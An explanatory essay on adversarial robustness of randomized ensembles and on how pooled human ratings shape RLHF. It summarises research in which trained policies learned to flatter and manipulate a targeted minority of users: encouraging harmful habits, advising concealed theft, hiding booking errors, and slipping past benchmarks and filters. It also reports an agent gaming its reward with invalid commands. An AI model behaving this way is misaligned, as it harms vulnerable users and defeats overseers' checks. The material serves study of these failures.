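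So an attack on one member may rarely fool the others even when an attacker who tries to fool several at once usually succeeds. The gap depends on whether a joint attack exists. For the same reason, finding that a flattering answer wins over one rater but not another would not show that averaging their approval protects against flattery, since some other answer might win over both.

### How much an ensemble can gain

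Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when an ensemble of two is worth using. Let r₁ and r₂ be the members' adversarial risks, and let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same alteration. Randomizing beats both members if and only if

q > |r₁ − r₂|

When this condition holds, it is always best to draw the two classifiers with equal probability, and the ensemble's risk is then (r₁ + r₂ − q)/2. This risk agrees with the formula for the average gap, because an even draw makes the gap one half on each of those images. If the condition fails, no mixture improves on the better classifier.

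The condition shows why boosted adversarial training did badly. Its second member had no adversarial training, and an attacker could fool it on practically every image, so r₂ was about 1. With r₁ at 0.543 for the ResNet-20, q would have to exceed 0.457, which means the attacker would have to be unable to fool both networks together on 84% of the images on which the first was vulnerable. The condition also rules out an uneven split such as 80 to 20 as the single best choice, although the search for the best weights by the method's designers had seemed to show that it was.

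For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag sort the members' risks from lowest to highest as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The ensemble's risk can't be lower than the smallest of r₁, r₂/2, r₃/3 and so on. An ensemble reaches this limit only if its members' weaknesses overlap very little. For example, if ten classifiers like A and B all had perpendicular weak directions, an attacker with a budget of 1 could fool only one at a time, and the risk would be 1/10.

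The ensemble's risk also can't be higher than that of its worst member, however likely each member is to be drawn. Ordinary ensembles, which average the members' scores and give one fixed answer, don't have this guarantee. An attacker can sometimes push the combined score across the decision threshold even when every member is fairly robust on its own.

These results guided the design of a training method called BARRE. It gives the first network standard adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the one before and trains on images that attack the whole current ensemble, including the new network. This is meant to keep each new network robust while making it hard to fool it and the others with the same image. During training, BARRE also recalculates the best probabilities for drawing each network.

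With ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network kept 42.0% accuracy under ARC, and a BARRE ensemble of five kept 47.4%. Five networks with ordinary adversarial training, which differed only in their random starting weights, kept 45.8%. About 70% of BARRE's improvement therefore required no attempt to make the networks differ. The five networks were equally good but had slightly different weaknesses, which was enough for a modest gain.

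The ensemble is far from its theoretical limit. If all five networks were as robust as the first, the lower bound on risk would be about 12%, or an accuracy of at most 88%. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the difficulty of reaching this limit to how often one adversarial image fools several networks.

A fixed ensemble was about as robust as a random one in this comparison. Four networks trained with MRBoost, a method for ensembles that average their scores, kept 46.3% accuracy, and a random BARRE ensemble of four kept 46.4%. The random ensemble needed a quarter of the computation per image because it ran one network instead of four.

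### Two labels and many labels

When there are only two labels, a designer doesn't need randomness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for every randomized classifier with two labels, there is a deterministic one with the same or lower adversarial risk. The deterministic classifier answers "1" whenever the probability that the randomized one would answer "1" exceeds a fixed threshold. An ensemble's risk equals the average risk of these threshold classifiers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the ensemble's.

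With A and B there are only two such rules. One answers "1" if either classifier does, and the other answers "1" only if both do. Suppose "1" is the correct label. The first rule is wrong only if the attacker fools both A and B, which the budget doesn't allow, so its risk is 0. The second is wrong if the attacker fools either one, so its risk is 1. Their average is ½, the same as the ensemble's risk. For images whose correct label is "0", the two risks would be swapped, so the better rule depends on the mix of images.

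A threshold rule can be more complicated than the classifiers it uses. The boundaries of A and B are straight lines, but the combined boundary has a corner, so a designer limited to simple classifiers may be unable to use the rule. In another of the paper's examples, with four points, no straight-line classifier has a risk below 1/3, but choosing between two of them with equal probability has a risk of 1/4. A designer with a wider choice of classifiers wouldn't need randomness there.

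Pinot and colleagues also considered two labels, but found that randomizing always helps. Their finding differs from the threshold result because only their attacker is penalized for each alteration. In their version with a fixed penalty per altered image, the ensemble draws the second classifier so rarely that the penalty outweighs the gain from fooling that classifier alone. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback also penalizes change, so their attacker may in that respect be the closer parallel to a policy in training.

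Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a general procedure for turning a robust randomized classifier into a deterministic one that is just as robust. When they applied it to an existing defense, random projection filters, removing the randomness made the defense more robust against several attacks. They also point out that a deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label, which matters for important decisions.

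Designers still propose random ensembles for tasks with two labels. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) propose one for fraud detection and cybersecurity in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. They train each member on a different subset of the input features and draw several members at random for each query. Their attacker sees only the returned label, and they measure robustness by the number of queries the attacker needs. As with earlier randomized defenses, a higher number only means a slower attack.

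With three or more labels, a randomized classifier can have lower risk than every deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give an example with five equally common images, each with a different correct label, arranged in a ring. The attacker can turn any two neighbors into the same in-between image. A deterministic classifier must give that image a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the neighbors. It can therefore protect at most two images, which can't be next to each other, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can give each in-between image either neighbor's label with equal probability. Every image then gets the right label at least half the time, and the risk is 1/2.

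Such a ring is impossible with two labels, because neighbors must have different labels and five images can't alternate between two. With more labels, the advantage of randomizing can grow. Suppose ten images have ten different labels, and the attacker can make any two look the same but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the ten, for a risk of 90%, while a randomized one can reduce the risk to 50%. As the number of labels increases, the difference between the two risks approaches one half.

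Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that randomness can help only if the images contain at least one of two structures. The first is a group in which the attacker can confuse any two images but not all of them at once. This can't occur when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, as it did for the accuracies in the table of ARC results. The second is a ring of an odd number of images, more than three, in which the attacker can confuse each image only with its two neighbors, or the same ring with the confusable and distinct pairs swapped. Neither structure guarantees a benefit, and checking whether the benefit reaches a given size is computationally hard in general. The proofs cover finite sets of points, and the examples with large benefits are artificial. How often natural photographs form these structures is unknown.

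## How many ratings become one training objective

An attacker who optimizes against a randomized ensemble works with a known average, in which each member is weighted by its probability. A developer has to build the corresponding average from ratings, and some ways of doing this produce an objective other than mean approval.

### The gradient of mean approval

Let R_i(x, y) be the rating that rater i gives response y to prompt x. The most direct objective is

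J = E_x E_y E_i [ R_i(x, y) ]

which averages over prompts, over the responses y that the policy writes, and over raters i drawn at random. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained a translation system this way, with one simulated rating for each translation. They based the simulated noise on human ratings, which vary a lot. A translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80.

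To find the gradient for a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and let R̄(y) be the mean approval of y.

1. J is the sum over responses of π(y) R̄(y). Only π depends on the policy's parameters, so ∇J is the sum of R̄(y) ∇π(y).
2. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), this sum is an average over the policy's own responses: ∇J = E_y[ R̄(y) ∇log π(y) ].
3. R̄(y) is an average over raters, so ∇J = E_y E_i[ R_i(y) ∇log π(y) ].

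The developer can therefore draw one response and one rater, multiply the rating by ∇log π(y), and get a gradient estimate that is correct on average. A batch of these estimates averages over raters, just as expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over transformations. EOT needs gradients through the classifier, but this method uses the rating only as a number, so a person can supply it.

Suppose the policy writes A or B with equal probability, and 60% of raters give A a thumbs-up (1 point) while 50% give B one. Mean approval rises with A's probability at a rate of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A single rating gives an estimate of +2 for a thumbs-up on A, −2 for a thumbs-up on B and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. The estimate is correct on average but so noisy that it takes about 220 ratings to bring the standard error down to 0.1. Subtracting the overall average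 of 0.55 from every rating reduces the number needed to about 100 without changing the expected result. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar correction.

Each response needs only one rating, and collecting more may be wasteful. A second rating of the same response reduces only the error due to raters, while rating a new response also reduces the error from sampling a limited number of the policy's responses.

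*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a commercial system that suggests code edits and learns directly from users in this way. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a share p of users would accept a suggestion, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore earns more than showing nothing whenever more than a quarter of users would accept it, regardless of which users they are.

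The estimate is unbiased only if the responses come from the current policy, which is why the company collects new data after every update. In addition, neither the choice of rater nor the choice of which ratings to keep can depend on the response. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they broke the second condition by discarding cases in which their coding agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad rating.

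Raters affect the expected gradient only through their average approval, R̄. Every rater might give one response a thumbs-up half the time, while another response always gets a thumbs-up from the same half of the raters and never from the rest. With one anonymous rating per response, both cases produce the same distribution of ratings, so training cannot distinguish random variation in each rater's judgment from consistent disagreement between raters.

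### Fitting a reward model first

A developer who uses a reward model first estimates the pooled judgment and then trains the policy on the estimate. If raters give numerical scores, the usual method is to choose the reward r(y) that minimizes the average of (r(y) − R_i(y))². That reward is the mean of the scores, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for raters who differ. With unlimited data, the policy would therefore have the same objective as before, without the noise.

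With limited data, some noise remains in the reward model and no longer averages out. Suppose a few unusually generous raters happened to judge one kind of response. If the policy trained directly on ratings, later raters would correct the error, but a fixed reward model repeats it every time, so the policy can exploit it. The altered images that overfitted to a few fixed rescaling patterns had a similar problem.

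Even a small error in the reward can matter, because under the KL penalty the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r(y)/τ). If one response scores 0.1 more than another, its relative odds rise 7-fold when τ is 0.05 and 22,000-fold when τ is 0.01. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that optimization can magnify minor pooling errors in this way.

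### Single labels and majority votes

Because people find fine-grained scoring difficult, developers usually collect pairwise comparisons. The simplest rule is to have one rater label each pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard view, in which each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, then A wins about 60% of the labels over many similar pairs, so the data reflect the size of the minority.

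Another common rule is to ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, three annotators judged each pair, and the designers dropped comparisons on which all three disagreed. If a share p of the population prefers A, and m raters (an odd number) judge the pair independently, A wins the majority with probability

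Σ C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m−k), summed over every k greater than m/2

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of m. For p = 0.6 and m = 5, this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. Majority voting pushes every share away from one half:

| Raters who prefer A | A wins, 3 raters | A wins, 5 raters | A wins, 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
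| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

This sharpening helps when the question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found majority voting underconfident in tests on 39 datasets, meaning the majority was right more often than its share of the vote suggested.

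When raters want different things, majority voting only makes the minority look smaller than it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. With only three annotators per post, though, the study couldn't tell differences in values from misreadings. Majority voting has the same effect on exploits. An exploit that fools 60% of raters wins 68% of five-rater votes, and one that fools 40% wins 32%.

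The sharpening carries over to the reward model. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) proved that scores fitted to majority labels are too large by a factor that grows roughly as √m. With a 60–40 split, five-rater votes increase the fitted score difference between the two responses from 0.41 to 0.77. For the policy, this has nearly the same effect as halving τ, so the KL penalty restrains it less. Majority labels have an advantage when the assumed formula for raters' choices is wrong, because the fitted model still improves as more people label each item. But the theory assumes that labelers share one underlying standard and differ only in their noise.

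A developer can instead keep the 60–40 split as a *soft label*. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that such labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings.

### The Bradley-Terry fit when raters differ

With only two responses, the Bradley-Terry model can match any split among raters exactly. A 60–40 split gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

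With three or more responses, the Bradley-Terry model also requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at 9 to 1, A must beat C at 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that when raters differ, the population may not follow a Bradley-Terry model even if every rater does.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response B, 90% of raters, including everyone who likes A, value it at 3, and the others value it at 1. Everyone values response C at 2. Each rater picks whichever response they value more. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to unlimited comparisons, in which every pair appears equally often, gives scores of about 0.15 for B, 0 for A and −1.03 for C.

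| Comparison | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

The fit predicts the wrong share for every pair. It also puts B first, although most raters prefer A and A's average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for B. But its predicted shares give the correct average win rate for each response: (40 + 90)/2 = 65% for B, 60% for A and 25% for C.

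Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this always determines the ranking. Their theorem states that standard preference learning from raters who differ ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here it amounts to the average probability of beating another response. Halpern and colleagues, who trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Zermelo, give a short proof:

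1. At the best fit, a small change in any one score r(y) leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative with respect to r(y) is proportional to y's predicted average win rate minus its actual one, so the two must be equal.
2. The predicted average win rate of a response with score t is f(t), the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(t − r(z)))) over the sampled responses z. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t.
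3. A higher score therefore goes with a higher actual win rate, and the two rankings agree.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, but a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that such a model can rank response B above response A even when every rater prefers A.

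The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In the example, if both responses in each pair come from the same pool, B ranks first only if C makes up more than a quarter of that pool. Adding near-copies of C could move B above A without any rater changing their mind. A direct rating of A doesn't depend on its rivals in this way. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same problem. In a survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars, they also found that a modest change in how often each answer appeared as a rival changed the top-ranked answer. Those rankings used preferences estimated from the survey rather than actual comparisons.

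Majority voting changes the ranking again. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry fit to the whole population's majority choices follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority. A comes first because it beats both rivals. When three raters vote on each pair, B still leads by 66% to 65%, but when five vote, A leads by 68% to 65%. So the number of raters per pair can change which response the policy learns to favor.

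Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count ranks responses by their average value if the noise redrawn for each comparison is independent and equally large for every response. This can fail when some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose a response is 1 point worse than its rivals. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point, the response wins 16% of the time. If the response is so hard to judge that the standard deviation rises to 3 points, it wins 37% of the time. A policy trained on comparisons, unlike one trained on averaged scores, can therefore gain by making weak answers hard to judge, even though the raters' errors average to zero.

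### Slight majorities and strong minorities

Comparisons also lose most of the information about how strongly raters feel. Suppose 60% of raters value B slightly more than A, by 0.1, while the other 40% value A more by 1. On average, A is better by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. If every rater picks the response they value more, B still wins 60% of the comparisons. The pooling rules treat this case as follows:

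| Rule | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | A ahead by 0.34 | Strength of preference, if raters use the scale alike | How widely raters disagree |
| One label per pair, then a Bradley-Terry fit | B ahead by 0.41 | Each response's average win rate | Strength of preference; some results for individual pairs |
| Majority of five, then a Bradley-Terry fit | B ahead by 0.77 | Which side is larger | Strength of preference; much of the minority's size |

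Averaged scores look best here, but they give more weight to raters who use the ends of the scale. A minority completely fooled by a response can outweigh a majority with mild doubts. Borda count uses only where each rater ranks a response, which limits the effect of extreme scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues see advantages in both methods. Ignoring strong preferences can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, such as low-income students who need to hear about a grant, but catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

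The result for B depends on raters almost never choosing the response they like less. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study raters who choose at random according to their own Bradley-Terry models, so each rater is less likely to pick the response they prefer when the preference is weak. In the example, if the 40% always choose A, then B wins most comparisons only if the other 60% choose it more than five times in six. If they choose it three times in four, B gets just 45% of the labels and A wins. Noise that is redrawn for each comparison can therefore help here, because it lets the strength of preferences affect the pooled shares.

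Gölz and colleagues use β for how sharply a rater's choices respond to differences in value, where value is measured from 0 to 1. When β is large and each rater makes one comparison, any method can, in the worst case, get only about 2/β of the best possible average value. For Borda count, the worst case is 1/β of the best possible value or less.

If raters always choose what they prefer, no pooling rule can reliably recover average value from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In one, half the raters value B 3 points more than A and half value it 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. In the other, half value B 1 point more and half value it 3 points less, so B is worse by 1 point on average. In both populations, half the raters choose B, so collecting more comparisons can't distinguish the two.

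Comparisons also don't reveal whether a response is acceptable at all, since only differences between scores affect the fit. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged responses one at a time, with three responses and three raters for each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority of raters accepted at least two of the three responses, so choosing a single winner would discard an acceptable answer. The raters accepted 65% of all responses, and independent ratings at that rate would give about 80%, so the result doesn't show that the raters belonged to different camps.

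None of these rules keeps track of which rater gave which judgment. Methods such as distributional preference learning estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, but recovering groups of raters generally requires knowing which judgments came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the mix of rater types, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

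## Exploits that work on a minority of raters

Pooled ratings don't record which raters a response fooled, so training can reward an exploit that works on only a few of them. The number of raters it must fool to be rewarded depends mainly on how strongly the others object.

### The break-even share

Imagine a chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant. This raises its rating by g among a share p of users, who love the praise, and lowers it by c among the rest, who find it a little silly. Mean approval changes by

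p·g − (1 − p)·c

which is positive when p·g + p·c > c. Averaging therefore rewards the exploit whenever

p > c/(g + c)

If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the praise gains 0.4 from each susceptible user, the break-even share is as follows:

| Loss among the other raters (c) | Susceptible share needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.25% |
| 0 | any share |

With c at 0.02, an exploit that 95% of raters mildly dislike still raises mean approval slightly.

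The other raters impose no penalty if they never see the exploit or don't notice it. This probably helps explain why, in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), one ordinary user's votes could make a model repeat false claims to everyone, even though the rest of the feedback was harmless.

An exploit that raises mean approval may not become much more common, because the KL penalty limits the effect of small gains. If 1% of raters like the exploit and the rest are indifferent, mean approval rises by 0.004. The ideal policy then raises the exploit's odds by 8% when τ is 0.05, and by 49% when τ is 0.01.

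Pairwise comparisons change the values of g and c. If raters always choose the response they like more, the exploit breaks even in a direct comparison when half of them prefer it. The threshold is lower if raters choose less consistently when their preference is weak. For example, if susceptible raters like the exploit by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, they choose it 88% of the time. If the others dislike it by 0.1 points, they still choose it 47.5% of the time, so the exploit breaks even when only about 6% of raters are susceptible. With many rival responses, the Borda count result from Siththaranjan and colleagues means the same rule applies to changes in a response's average win rate.

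### What a rater cue changes

The formula assumes that the policy treats everyone alike. If only 2% of users are susceptible, and the rest dislike the exploit as much as those users like it (g = c = 0.4), using it on everyone changes mean approval by

0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.4 = −0.384

and training should quickly remove it. A policy with a rater cue can be selective. If it uses the exploit on 90% of the susceptible users and mistakenly on 1% of the others, the change is

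0.02 × 0.90 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0072 − 0.0039 ≈ +0.003

The break-even rule still holds, but p is now the susceptible share of the people on whom the policy uses the exploit. In this example that share is 65%, above the 50% needed. If the policy mistakenly used the exploit on 2% of the users who aren't susceptible instead of 1%, the share would drop to 48% and the exploit would no longer raise average approval.

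So when the susceptible group is rare and everyone else objects strongly, a policy needs a very good cue to which users are susceptible. In this example, it must use the exploit at least 49 times as often on a susceptible user as on anyone else. If the others lose only 0.02, a ratio of about 2.5 is enough.

### A different exploit for each rater

Cues about the rater also remove the protection that comes from differences between raters. For randomized ensembles, the matching-penny gap measures this kind of protection. In the analysis by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, it exists only because the attacker doesn't know which classifier will be drawn.

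In the earlier example of the point on a map, such an attacker succeeds half the time, but one who learns which classifier will answer always succeeds. In general, knowing the classifier raises the attacker's success rate by exactly the gap, so the ensemble loses all the protection that randomizing gave it. In the map example, a cue that identifies the classifier correctly three times in four removes half of that protection.

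The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are liberal and half are conservative, and endorsing one side's politics raises an answer's rating by 0.4 among users on that side and lowers it by 0.4 among the rest. A policy that can't tell which side a user is on gains nothing on average by endorsing either. If it can always tell, it gains 0.4 from every user by endorsing that user's side, and if it guesses right three times in four, it gains 0.2 on average.

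Training on user feedback tends to give the model cues about the rater, because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. A political question often reveals the asker's opinion, and some chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a policy would actually learn to use such cues. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

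1. The policy replies to simulated users, whose opening situations come from a pool of about 128,000 that another model wrote.
2. A language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers take the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
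4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) makes replies like the first group more probable and replies like the second group less probable. Unlike direct preference optimization, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

The averaging in step 2 removes much of the redrawn noise that real ratings would contain, so the experiment mostly tests persistent errors. In the first runs, every user was *gameable*, meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating from them. There were four settings:

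| Setting | What wins a good rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing about an error that the user can't see | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A good experience after the user takes a risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users take it |
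| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one of the therapy conversations, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The trained policy called the plan clever and recommended monitoring the inventory so nobody would notice.

Harmful behavior also increased in three sizes of Gemma 2, another model family. A different training method, in which the model learns to imitate only the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

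### When 2% of users are gameable

Users can't all be expected to reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues also trained policies in the therapy setting on populations that mixed gameable users with others. Each prompt included a short profile of the user. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested that the users made their own decisions.

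When 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the others suitable advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank.

How the researchers selected examples may have strengthened the exploit. Only the top 6.25% of conversations became thumbs-up examples, so if the researchers ranked all users' conversations together, as their published algorithm suggests, the 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of those examples. In a plain average, these users would have a weight of 2%.

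The policy might also have used the word "gullible" to identify whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues tested this with populations in which half the users were gameable. In one run, the profiles differed only in the users' favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned the harmful behavior faster than with the original profiles, possibly because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. A policy can therefore learn to target users by a cue that is meaningless in itself, as long as the cue correlates with their ratings.

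Other runs gave the policy no user profiles. When the opening messages gave only subtle hints, the policy had trouble telling users apart after one message but not after two. When the openings were identical, it had to learn about the user during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

These last two rates show how much the result for 2% depends on a clear cue. The policy was 3.75 times as likely to behave harmfully with a gameable user as with another user. If gameable users reward the harm as strongly as others punish it, behavior that selective raises average reward only when more than 21% of users are gameable. If only 2% are gameable, they would have to reward the harm more than 13 times as strongly as others punish it. Williams and colleagues also expect the two rates to change with the share of gameable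 users, since a policy that is unsure about a user does best by considering how common each type is.

### Why benchmarks missed the behavior

In the worked example with 2% of users susceptible, the policy uses the exploit in only 2.8% of conversations. A standard benchmark may not contain the cue, in which case nothing would trigger the exploit.

Williams and colleagues ran two tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the merits. One tested whether a model's answers to quiz questions changed when the user suggested an answer. The other tested whether its feedback on a poem, argument or piece of math became kinder when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. A third test measured toxic language.

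Even policies trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. This surprised the researchers, because the harmful behavior had carried over between their own settings and they had expected most of the benchmarks to detect it.

AI judges could recognize harmful replies in the therapy and political conversations, but they often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two settings. Using judges to detect these replies also requires conversations like those in training, which outside testers may not have.

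Reading the policy's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a policy trained with users of whom 10% were gameable to think privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though it sometimes explicitly considered manipulating people for their own benefit.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior by mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when that data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the policy's safety gains look larger than they were.

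The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In separate runs, they gave the filter a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding errors from them was deceptive, but this didn't seem to help much.

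A filter works like an extra rater with a veto. Exploits it recognizes go unrewarded, so training favors any that get past both the user and the filter. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

### Are anonymous annotators harder to game?

Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to game than users. The policy normally can't tell who will judge it, so training rewards only tricks that work on average across annotators. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the model before rating it, because their messages give the policy information about them. They also expect annotators and AI judges to remain exploitable to some degree, since neither sees everything the model does or judges perfectly.

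The argument seems right, but a trick can raise average approval without working on most raters. Anonymity protects well against exploits that other raters would punish, but it does little against a small flourish that a few raters love and the rest ignore.

Some preference data point in the same direction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the results were:

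| Dataset | Who judges | Margin for the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, judging as if they had written the request | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | −2.3 points |

People voting on a public chatbot site rewarded misplaced agreement much more than the paid workers did. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the voters' anonymity may explain only part of the difference. Across all types of claim, the preference for agreement was weak. It was stronger when users signaled that they weren't open to disagreement, a cue that a policy could learn to use.

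### How far the simulations carry over to real users

The researchers' instructions largely determined how much the simulated users rewarded harmful replies and how clearly they revealed their weaknesses. Some features were plainly artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed and risky choices that turned out well for the user in the advice setting. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to show that targeted manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They considered an experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical.

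*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model partly on real users' reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained policies on its score together with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the policy trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version trained without the heart score.

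That policy was more cheerful but 16% worse on the researchers' measure of helpfulness. It had learned to say goodbye needlessly because replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data. The word appeared in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the version trained without hearts. Some users who typed gibberish got repeated goodbyes.

Users who dislike a reply can barely penalize it. They can only withhold a heart, which nearly everyone does anyway, so c can hardly exceed 0.001. An exploit that raises the chance of a heart by 5 percentage points among susceptible users would produce a net gain in hearts once those users made up about 2% of all users. The whole 28% increase amounts to one extra heart for every 3,600 replies, so a small group could account for all of it.

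The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already most common. This is consistent with either a susceptible minority or a slight effect on many people. Han and colleagues break down the results by type of conversation and not by user, so the results can't distinguish between the two.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update in tests generally seemed to like it. The episode therefore isn't good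 evidence that a minority of raters drove the change, but it does show that average approval can be high while a model gets worse.

### Memory and personalization

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their behavior when they know something about the user. The researchers collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students, then asked several models for personal advice with and without a memory profile built from each student's conversations. The profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4's 33% more, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1's.

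Some of the sycophancy may have nothing to do with recognizing the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic after synthetic conversations that didn't come from any of the students. The study's results on politics are clearer. The students rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views, and the ratings rose only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

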